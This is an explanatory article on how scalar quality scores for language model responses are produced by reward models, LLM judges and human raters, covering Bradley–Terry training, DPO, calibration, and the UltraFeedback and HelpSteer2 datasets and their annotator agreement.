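# Scalar reward scores for language model responses: how they are produced, how reliable they are, and how they serve as training labels

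## How a response gets a single number

A quality score is a single number rating how good a language model's response is. Developers use these scores to turn a raw language model into an assistant. They sample several responses to a question and keep the highest-scoring one, remove low-scoring examples from training data, and train models to write responses that score well. Some methods include the score in the training input as a label beside the response, such as "quality 8", so that a user can later ask for a 10.

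The number can come from a reward model (a language model fitted with a numeric output and trained to give better responses higher scores), an LLM judge (a language model prompted to write a rating), or human raters. Much of the data is public, in preference datasets, which contain prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which is better or how good each one is. An 8 from one source may not mean the same as an 8 from another, and how meaningful the score has to be depends on how the developer wants to use it.

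### Two answers about the moon

A language model might give two responses to the prompt "Why does the moon look bigger near the horizon?" Response A correctly explains that the moon's width in the sky hardly changes and that the effect is an illusion. Response B incorrectly claims that the air near the ground magnifies the moon like a lens.

A human rater can grade each response on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 4, or pick the better of two. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists both as forms of human feedback. Picking is often easier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found this in some of the tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but knows which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

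OpenAI used both kinds of feedback for InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt to produce training data, and graded single responses from 1 to 7 to evaluate the finished models. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. So roughly one judgment in four would have been different if another contractor had made it. Such errors and chance disagreements are called label noise.

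An LLM judge also produces a score, but writes it as text. Its prompt contains instructions, the question and the response, and its output might end with "8 out of 10", from which a short program extracts the 8. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls this pointwise scoring because each response is scored separately. In pairwise scoring, the judge reads two responses and names a winner. The best-known judge prompt, from the chatbot test MT-Bench, is pairwise. In the version reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, ignoring the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. The two formats can give different results with the same judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested each judge with absolute ratings and with a choice among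 four responses, and reported whichever worked better. An accuracy figure for a judge may therefore describe its choices rather than its ratings.

A reward model might give response A a score of 1.7 and response B a score of −0.3. The scale has no maximum or minimum, and whatever meaning the scores have comes from how engineers train the model.

### Building and training a reward model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, a vector, at every token. In ordinary use a last layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, engineers remove this layer and put in its place a linear layer with a single output. If *h* is the vector at the final token, the score is

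$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h + b$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and *w* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The final token is the natural place to take the reading, because the model works from left to right and only the last vector can depend on the whole of the prompt and the response.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) give a typical recipe in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They started from LLaMA-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, added one linear layer on the last token's vector, and trained with a single pass over fewer than 200,000 comparisons. They cut texts longer than 512 tokens from the left to keep as much of the response as possible, even if part of the prompt was lost.

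The training data consist of pairs: a chosen response, which won the comparison, and a rejected response, which lost it. The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> is the score gap. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded outcome:

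$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and grows almost in proportion to the gap when the rejected one scores higher.

| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
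| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The moon scores of 1.7 and −0.3 differ by 2, which implies that about 88 people in 100 would prefer A. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The size of the gap is meaningful because wrong predictions add more to the loss when they are more confident. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and 73 percent prefer A. The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1, and 0.66 at a gap of 2, so training settles at 1. Real datasets seldom have this many comparisons per pair, though. Most pairs get one label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling however wide the gap gets. The gap stays limited because similar pairs have the opposite label and because training ends early. Under the formula, a gap of 1 should mean that 73 percent of people prefer A, but one has to measure whether this holds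 for a given reward model.

The logistic curve is an assumption too. It implies that a response has practically no chance of winning if its score is far enough below the other's, but people misread and misclick at some constant rate, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. A gap of 3 then gives the higher-scored response a 91 percent chance of winning, compared with 95 percent under the plain formula, and no gap can raise that chance above 95 percent.

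Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. It is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. In TAMER, an early system that learned from human feedback, people scored an agent's actions directly and the system fitted a reward model to the scores, according to Lambert. Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and said which looked better, usually within five seconds. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough to train a reward model for a task. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, then to summaries, then to InstructGPT in 2022. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods there.

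### Gaps without levels

Adding 100 to both moon scores gives A 101.7 and B 99.7. The gap is still 2, so the predicted preference is still 88 percent and the loss is unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, such as 100 for the moon question and −5 for a request for a poem, without changing the loss over the entire dataset. Such a constant is a prompt offset. If *r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*), then *c*(*x*) cancels in the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and note that equivalent functions induce the same preferences. Zhao concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt and that nobody should read the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

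Developers sometimes set the level of the scores by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that responses written by its contractors had an average score of 0. But this adds the same constant to every score, so any difference in level between a question about the moon and a request for a poem remains. Since one network scores every prompt, these differences will follow whatever features of the prompt affect its output, so they will hardly be random, and the training comparisons contain nothing that would correct them.

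The alternative is regression on ratings, in which the engineer trains the model to reproduce a grade *s* for each response, for instance by minimising the squared error (*r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)². With human grades of 4 and 1 for the moon responses, predictions of 4 and 1 have an error of zero, and predictions of 5 and 2 have an error of 1 each. The Bradley–Terry loss is identical for both sets of predictions, because the gap is 3 in each. Regression therefore fixes the level of the scores, so a 4 for the moon and a 4 for a poem refer to the same mark on the same scale. How useful that is depends on the people or judges who gave the grades. If a lenient rater graded the poems and a strict one graded the science questions, a model that fits the grades perfectly will reproduce the difference in strictness as if it were a difference in quality.

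An outcome reward model scores solutions to problems with checkable answers. Lambert describes it as trained on individual solutions rather than pairs, each labeled 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, so its output estimates the probability that the answer is right. The absolute value of that score can be checked against how often the answers are correct, which isn't possible for open-ended questions.

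Developers often collect ratings but then reduce them to a chosen and a rejected response, which Lambert calls the most common practice. Cheng and colleagues, for example, turned GPT-4's grades into pairs and discarded pairs with equal grades. When Meta trained Llama 2, it kept some information about how far apart the grades were. It subtracted a margin from the gap between the two scores inside the loss, so the model had to separate the scores by more before the loss became small. In Lambert's example, a pair with grades of 5 and 2 has a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

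### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs to train the language model itself. Rafailov and colleagues began from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on a reward model: raise the average reward, but pay a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. The best possible solution to that problem has a known form. The trained model π gives each response the reference model's probability, multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup> and divided by a normalising constant *Z*(*x*). Write *q*(*x*, *y*) for the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Solving for the reward then gives

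$$r(x,y) = \beta \log q(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. It is a prompt offset, and it cancels in the gap. That cancellation is what makes the method practical, since nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) for a real language model. Putting the remaining gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, here with *q* written out as a ratio for each response:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

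The loss compares the chosen and rejected responses by the ratio of each one's current probability to its probability before training, and it falls as the chosen response's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.63, so widening the gap further can still reduce it considerably.

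This formula has no term for a grade. A pair graded 9 and 2 enters it the same way as a pair graded 6 and 5, as one winner and one loser. DPO does give larger updates to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly, but it calculates that weight from the model's current probabilities, not from the difference in grades. If two responses were close in quality and the worse one happened to get the 6, DPO will still push the model towards it, and the push will be stronger the more the model favours the better response.

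### Testing whether the better response scores higher

The standard check on a scorer is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt in which the response labelled better gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50 percent. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to compare a reward model with an LLM judge, both trained from the same seven-billion-parameter model on the same human preferences. On creative writing, the reward model was right for 69.4 percent of pairs and the judge for 72.4 percent. The figures were 84.8 and 85.0 percent on mathematics, and 69.4 and 70.1 percent on code. The judge wrote out its reasons and then named the better response, so these results don't show how good its written ratings would have been.

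Reward models' accuracy on ordinary preference data has a low ceiling because the labels are noisy. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put that ceiling at 60 to 70 percent for the older public test sets. They built RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, mainly from pairs with a verifiable reason why one response is better, such as working code against code with a bug, or a reference solution in mathematics against a faulty one. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher. The test has 358 items of ordinary chat, 456 of hard chat with trick questions and responses that look good but answer a different prompt, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. The older test sets count as a fifth section at half weight.

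The best open model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on hard chat. Reward models soon scored near the top of the scale, and Malik and colleagues replaced the pairs with sets of four responses, only one of them right. This change lowers the accuracy of guessing to 25 percent, and existing models scored about 20 points lower on average.

RewardBench counts a win by 0.01 the same as a win by 5, and it never compares responses to different prompts. A perfect result would show that a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly. A developer needs only that ranking to sample ten responses and keep the best, or to pick a winner and a loser for DPO. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt, or stretching the scale, is harmless for these uses because the ranking stays the same.

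Other uses depend on the size of the gap between two scores. A developer who discards close pairs as toss-ups, or who trains with a margin as Meta did, relies on a gap of 1 being a closer call than a gap of 3. Calibration is stricter and requires that, among all pairs with a gap of 1, the higher-scored response win about 73 percent of the time. Expected calibration error measures the average difference between the implied win rate and the observed one. A reward model can order almost every pair correctly and still be poorly calibrated, for instance by giving a gap of 6 to pairs on which people split two to one.

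A score must mean the same thing across prompts if it is used to apply a single threshold, to select the best responses from a pool of many prompts, or as a training label. The label "quality 8", for example, has to mean the same thing for a poem as for an explanation of the moon. Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the reward model that gave the moon responses 1.7 and −0.3 gives two poems 7 and 6. Both orderings may be right and both gaps well calibrated, but a filter that keeps everything above 5 would keep both poems, including the lower-scoring one, and throw away the correct explanation of the moon.

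## UltraFeedback: scores written by a language model

Unlike a reward model trained on pairs, an LLM judge rates responses on a fixed scale. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset from 2023, contains more than a million such ratings, all from OpenAI's GPT-4. Cui, Yuan and colleagues built it as a cheaper substitute for human feedback (*UltraFeedback*, 2024). Developers have used the dataset to train open chat models such as Zephyr and Tülu.

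### Collecting and rating the responses

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, which include conversations users had shared online, synthetic tasks, and questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They had four models respond to each instruction, drawn at random from a pool of 17 ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B. To make the responses more varied, they also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty. The pool contained several sizes of the same model, so that similar writing styles would appear at different levels of quality. Otherwise, a reward model might learn to recognise a strong model's style instead of the quality of a response.

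UltraFeedback contains 255,864 responses. GPT-4 rated each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness is whether the claims are correct, and honesty is whether the response expresses the right amount of confidence in them.

Language models can rate the same response differently each time, so Cui and colleagues took four measures to keep the ratings consistent. GPT-4 rated one aspect at a time, so no rating required weighing a factual error against a clear explanation. The prompt for each aspect described every score on the scale. For instruction-following, a 1 meant an irrelevant response and a 5 meant one that met every requirement. All four responses to an instruction appeared in the same prompt, which made GPT-4 more likely to apply one standard to them. Finally, GPT-4 had to write a rationale for each rating.

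In one published example, a user asks when to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 rated four answers for instruction-following. It gave a two-sentence answer from Falcon-40B a 3 and its own answer a 4, on the grounds that its own could have been more detailed. It gave longer answers from two other models a 5 each, so these ratings don't rank one of those two above the other.

Cui and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three students on 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback. Each judge could pick a winner or call a tie, so guessing would give 33 percent agreement. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7 percent of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55 to 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 therefore predicted a student's preferences about as well as another student did. It agreed with the majority of the three more often, 68.6 percent of the time.

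### Two different scores for the same response

GPT-4 also critiqued each response in a separate prompt that contained only that response. The critique included suggestions for improvement and ended with an overall score from 1 to 10. Each response therefore has two numbers that could serve as its quality score, the overall score and the average of the four aspect ratings, which runs from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. A 5 is the highest possible average but a middling overall score.

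To find out which was more useful, Cui and colleagues trained versions of their reward model, UltraRM, on each. They started from LLaMA2-13B and combined the UltraFeedback pairs with about 410,000 pairs from three datasets of human preferences. They then measured pairwise accuracy on four human-labelled test sets.

| | Averaged aspect score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
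| Responses in each GPT-4 prompt | Four | One |
| UltraRM's accuracy, average of four test sets | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraRM's accuracy on WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |

Most of the difference comes from WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions that require web research. The two versions tied on one of the other three test sets and were within a point of each other on the remaining two. WebGPT was the only one of the four whose source contributed no training data, so the score on it depends most on what UltraRM learned from UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback supplied 45 percent of the training pairs, and the other 55 percent were identical in both versions, which probably reduced the difference between them.

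Cui and colleagues suggest two explanations. Rating separate aspects may be more precise than giving one overall score, and rating four responses together may prevent GPT-4 from changing its standard between them. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which matters more.

An error in the overall scores may also have contributed. Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the chosen responses by score in late 2023 and found some with an overall score of 10 and a very negative critique. It narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples and reported it to the maintainers of UltraFeedback and to the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr, who had used the overall scores. If Cui and colleagues trained the second version of UltraRM on uncorrected scores, part of its disadvantage comes from this bug.

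When Argilla switched to the averaged aspect ratings, the chosen response changed for about half of the instructions. The bug explains only a small part of this, because 2,000 examples could affect at most 3 percent of instructions. Ties for the highest score probably explain some of the rest. But GPT-4 also seems to have often rated a different response highest when it scored four responses together on separate aspects than when it gave each an overall score.

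Yet the change made little difference to the trained model. Argilla used the new pairs to train Notus, released on 1 December 2023, and otherwise kept Zephyr's training method unchanged. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, Notus won 91.4 percent of its comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6 percent. On MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 out of 10 and Zephyr 7.34. One likely reason is that the best two of four responses are often close in quality, so choosing the wrong one does little harm if the rejected response is clearly worse. GPT-4 also judges both tests, so the scores may not reflect differences that GPT-4 is bad at detecting.

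### Turning scores into pairs

Four responses make six pairs per prompt, so UltraFeedback could provide up to 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues used 340,025 of them to train UltraRM. They don't explain the gap, but ties probably account for most of the missing 11 percent, because a tied pair has no chosen response. They kept some information about how far apart the two scores in each pair were by adding a margin to the loss, as Meta did for Llama 2.

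The versions of UltraFeedback for DPO keep less of the rating information, reducing the 16 ratings for each instruction to one preference between two responses. Suppose four responses have average ratings of 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 1.5. The usual procedure takes the response rated 4.75 as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. A third of the time, the rejected response is the one rated 4.5, and DPO treats that pair the same as a pair rated 4.75 and 1.5.

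Averaging the aspects has already discarded information. A response with three 5s and a 1 for truthfulness has the same average, 4, as a response with four 4s. A developer who cares most about truthfulness would prefer the second, but the average gives a false statement no more weight than a lack of detail.

Safety isn't among the four aspects. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models ranked the responses in the same order as the labels for 73.0 and 74.6 percent of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety ratings did so for only 45.2 percent. The paper suggests that the labels may reflect a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. That may be true of some pairs, but 45.2 percent is close to chance, and Cui and colleagues did not set out to include conversations about safety, so most pairs probably give a safety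 scorer little to judge. The comparison also doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because the other scorers make mistakes too.

Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists Argilla's version, with 63,600 pairs, and two later ones. The first removes the instructions that UltraFeedback had taken from TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. Models trained on the original data had seen the test questions, and Argilla warned that the TruthfulQA results of Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. The second pairs the chosen response with every rejected response instead of a random one. Other training methods use the scores directly as labels, without converting them to pairs.

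### Harsh judges, lenient judges and ties

Newer judges don't necessarily use a scale as people do. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested 33 combinations of judge model and method on workplace tasks rather than preference data. They compared the judges with 4,501 ratings of AI responses by people with experience in each occupation. The ratings ran from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without editing.

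The judges ranked responses moderately well. Their median pairwise accuracy was 63.1 percent, counting a tie as half right, and the best judge reached 65.8 percent. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the errors may be the workers' rather than the judges'. But a simple statistical model that used only the words in the response reached 64.3 percent after training on about 36,600 of the workers' ratings.

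Their scores differed far more than their rankings. The workers rated 61.1 percent of the responses 7 or higher, compared with 3.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 97.9 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Shifting a judge's average isn't always enough to correct its scores. GPT-OSS-120B's mean rating was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its ratings clustered near the threshold, and it rated 78.4 percent of responses 7 or higher.

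Llama's results also show that leaving out ties can overstate accuracy. Llama gave nearly every response the same rating, so it ranked one response above the other in only 5.1 percent of the pairs. It was right on 63.1 percent of those, but when ties are counted as half right, its accuracy falls to 50.7 percent, little better than guessing.

Rating several responses together reduces ties. The median proprietary model that rated one response at a time gave different scores to the two responses in 66 percent of pairs, compared with 90 percent for the median judge that saw some examples and rated about five responses together. The two groups contain different models, so the prompt may not be the only cause, but the result supports Cui and colleagues' decision to have several responses rated together for UltraFeedback.

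However, this change may make ratings harder to compare across tasks. When Lyu and Thompson made it for one fine-tuned judge, the judge's pairwise accuracy rose from 59.6 to 65.8 percent, but the correlation between its average rating for a task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The judge gave the best response in each group a high rating and the worst a low one, and its ratings contained less information about whether the whole group was good. The correlation also fell in a separate set of tasks and workers, but the fall was clear in only one line of fine-tuned models, and the prompt had changed in several ways at once. If GPT-4 did something similar in UltraFeedback, a 5 could partly mean "the best of these four", and two 5s from different instructions would be less comparable than the written standards suggest.

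### Changing the prompt and the scale

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found much better agreement with human ratings. Ten models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, using three prompts and four scales, for a total of 120 judge designs per task. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. Judging the tone of a sentence is easier than judging the quality of a long response. The human scores were also less noisy than Lyu and Thompson's because 10 to 15 people had rated each sentence.

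Even so, changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which the judges' toxicity ratings were too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the models treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer prompts that explained what the scores meant reduced the problem. The typical error on an individual sentence was 0.44 points with finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, or 0 to 100) and 0.55 with the two seven-point scales.

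No model was consistently the best judge. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, and ninth out of ten in two others. A developer who tests several judges with one prompt may therefore choose the model that happens to suit that prompt.

### Averaging, token probabilities and reasoning

A judge's rating varies partly at random, so it helps to ask several times and average the ratings. If the random errors are independent, averaging nine ratings reduces their typical size to a third. But averaging doesn't correct a judge that is always too harsh. In Lyu and Thompson's tests, judges that combined repeated ratings still scored responses about 1.5 points lower than the workers did.

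Averaging scores from different models can help with this, because some models score harshly and others leniently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35 percent for toxicity and 37 percent for sentiment. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the models share, such as giving higher scores to neatly formatted responses.

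In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove that agreement between judges can't always distinguish quality from a shared bias. In their simplified case, quality and an irrelevant feature such as formatting both affect every judge's score. The scores would have the same statistical pattern if the two were swapped, so collecting more scores can't reveal which one is quality. They therefore rewrite responses to change the formatting or length but not the content, measure how the scores change, and give less weight to the combinations of judges most affected by these changes.

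They tested this on preference data in November, with panels of small open models. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 59.6 percent with plain averaging to 65.8 percent. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings from 0 to 4, the average error fell only from 0.98 to 0.95 points, so most of the disagreement with human ratings remained after they removed the biases they targeted.

A developer can also get a finer score from a single judgment by reading the judge's token probabilities. Suppose the judge gives "7" a probability of 30 percent, "8" 50 percent and "9" 20 percent. The most likely written rating is 8, but the weighted average is 7.9. If another response also gets an 8 but has a weighted average of 8.3, the two no longer tie. This requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

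Letting the judge reason before its final answer can improve its accuracy. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to name the better of two responses, reconsider, and then give a final answer. Across three tests of preference judgments, its average accuracy was 76.8 percent for first answers and 82.9 percent for final answers. The gain was 2.3 points on RewardBench and 9.4 on RM-Bench, which was harder for the judge. First answers were more reliable when the judge gave them a much higher probability than the alternative. Skipping the reasoning when one answer was about 150 times as likely as the other still gave an average accuracy of 81.1 percent.

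Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw no such benefit when they varied the amount of reasoning. Their judges decided whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, but they were given the right answer to each question, so there was less to work out. Neither experiment tested whether reasoning makes numerical ratings more consistent.

### Matching the scores to human ratings

If a judge model is consistently harsh or uses only part of the scale, a developer can collect human ratings for a small sample and use them to adjust the judge's scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares 17 ways of doing this. The comparison used 62,621 ratings from four judge models on five datasets, including HelpSteer2, with 30 percent of the data kept for testing.

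The method that did best overall matches positions in the two distributions. If *F*<sub>J</sub>(*j*) is the share of the judge's scores at or below *j*, and *F*<sub>H</sub> is the same function for human scores, the converted score is

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}(F_J(j))$$

Suppose the judge gives 60 percent of responses a 3 or lower, while people give 30 percent a 3 or lower and 60 percent a 4 or lower. The judge's 3 becomes a 4. Adjusting scores this way reduced the typical error by 31 percent, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and raised the share of exact matches from about 42 to 55 percent. A version that used the judge's whole probability distribution matched the spread of human ratings slightly better but had the same typical error.

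For methods that learn from examples as they arrive, stopping after 200 human ratings typically gave about the same error as using all of them. Correction also made some cheaper judges more competitive. Averaged over all the methods, it closed 84 percent of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, but one very small model, Qwen3.5-2b, fell further behind.

Correction barely changed the ranking of responses, and the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. The matching method never converts a higher judge score into a lower one, so it can't reverse the order of two responses, and responses with the same score stay tied. It therefore helps a developer who wants to keep every response that scores above a 4, but not one who only needs the best of ten.

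It also works best when the judge makes the same kind of error throughout. All the methods performed poorly on BiGGen Bench, a dataset where each prompt has its own scoring instructions. If a judge is too harsh on one prompt and too lenient on another, a single conversion can't correct both errors, because the same raw 3 should become a 4 on the first prompt and a 2 on the second.

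## HelpSteer2: human ratings and human comparisons of the same responses

Adjusting a judge's scores to match human ratings helps only if the human ratings are reliable. HelpSteer2, a dataset NVIDIA released in June 2024, is good for checking this because the same people rated and compared the responses, and NVIDIA published how often they agreed.

### Five ratings and a comparison

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts, each with two responses. More than 95 percent of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, and most of the responses come from NVIDIA's own models. The annotators were about 1,000 people in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI. NVIDIA left out prompts that contained code or weren't in English because it didn't expect the annotators to be able to judge them.

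In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A 4 for helpfulness means perfectly helpful, a 3 mostly helpful, and a 0 not helpful. A 4 for verbosity means only that the response is long and detailed, which may or may not be good. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three's helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The first HelpSteer dataset had only one annotator per response.

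After rating both responses, the annotators compared them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues published these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024). The scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), where 1 means the second is slightly better and 2 means it is better. The scale has no 0 because NVIDIA wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of calling a tie. Annotators could also say that neither response was valid.

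Under the guidelines, annotators had to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. "Slightly better" applied when the responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" applied when one response was correct and the other wasn't, so the two moon responses from earlier would get −3 if the correct one came first.

### Cohen's kappa

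NVIDIA measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here *O*<sub>ij</sub> is how often one annotator rates a response *i* and another rates it *j*, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is how often this would happen if the two annotators' ratings were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between ratings of 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

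The final helpfulness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27, so two unrelated ratings would have an average squared difference of about 3.2. At a kappa of 0.791, that average would be 0.67, which means two annotators would typically differ by about 0.8 points. At a kappa of 0.465, they would typically differ by about 1.3 points.

| | Kappa before filtering | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
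| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |
| Preference between the two responses | 0.489 | 0.878 |

Kappa can be low even when people disagree only slightly. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so even unrelated ratings would usually be close together, and small disagreements reduce kappa a lot.

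### Reliable raters or missing hard cases

Some of the improvement in the ratings came from better annotation. NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. But the companies also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and when a response had more than three ratings, they kept only the three that agreed most. These steps raised the kappa for helpfulness to 0.706. NVIDIA then removed the samples where the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response differed by more than 2 points, about 10 percent of the total, which raised the kappa to 0.791. Overall, the dataset leaves out about half of all annotations.

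For the comparisons, the increase from 0.489 to 0.878 came entirely from filtering:

- NVIDIA kept the three most similar annotations for each pair, and removed the 10 percent of pairs where even these differed by more than 2 points. Kappa rose to 0.843.
- It averaged the three annotations, rounded the result to a whole number, and removed the 22 percent of pairs where this gave 0. Choices of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to −0.33 and round to 0. Kappa rose to 0.878, and 7,118 pairs remained.

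Keeping the most similar annotations will raise kappa even if the annotators are unreliable. If five people rate a response 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the three closest ratings could be 0, 1 and 2 or, just as easily, 2, 3 and 4. The ratings in each set differ by no more than 2 points, so the response could stay in the dataset with either a low or a high rating.

The final kappa therefore measures only how consistent the remaining labels are. The figures from before filtering are a better guide to how well a new annotator would agree with the existing ones on a new response.

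Some of the removed disagreements were also differences in taste rather than mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the missing annotations with help from HelpSteer2's creators. They used the difference between an annotator's two helpfulness ratings as that person's preference. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.389. In 24 percent of about 12,000 response pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference.

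They then examined a sample of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed, and a pair could have more than one cause. Annotators differed over response length in 44 percent of the pairs, formatting in 32 percent, and errors in 24 percent. In 22 percent, the prompt was ambiguous. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One model described itself as a reliable database, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so more careful annotators might still disagree.

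Filtering improved the reward models that NVIDIA trained on the comparisons. Their accuracy on RewardBench was 93.7 percent with the filtered data, 92.7 percent when NVIDIA put back the pairs with wide disagreement, and 92.3 percent when it also used every annotation instead of the three most similar. But most RewardBench pairs have a clear right answer, so the test can't show whether a reward model recognises pairs on which people disagree.

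Zhang and colleagues found that the score gaps from an ordinary reward model don't reliably show whether annotators disagreed. They trained a model by regression on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings. Its average score gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response, and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one response and some strongly preferred the other. Given one pair of each kind, the size of the gap identified the divisive pair 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A single score can't distinguish a response that every annotator finds mediocre from one that half rate very highly and half rate very poorly. A model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating identified the divisive pair 65 percent of the time, with nearly the same pairwise accuracy as the regression model.

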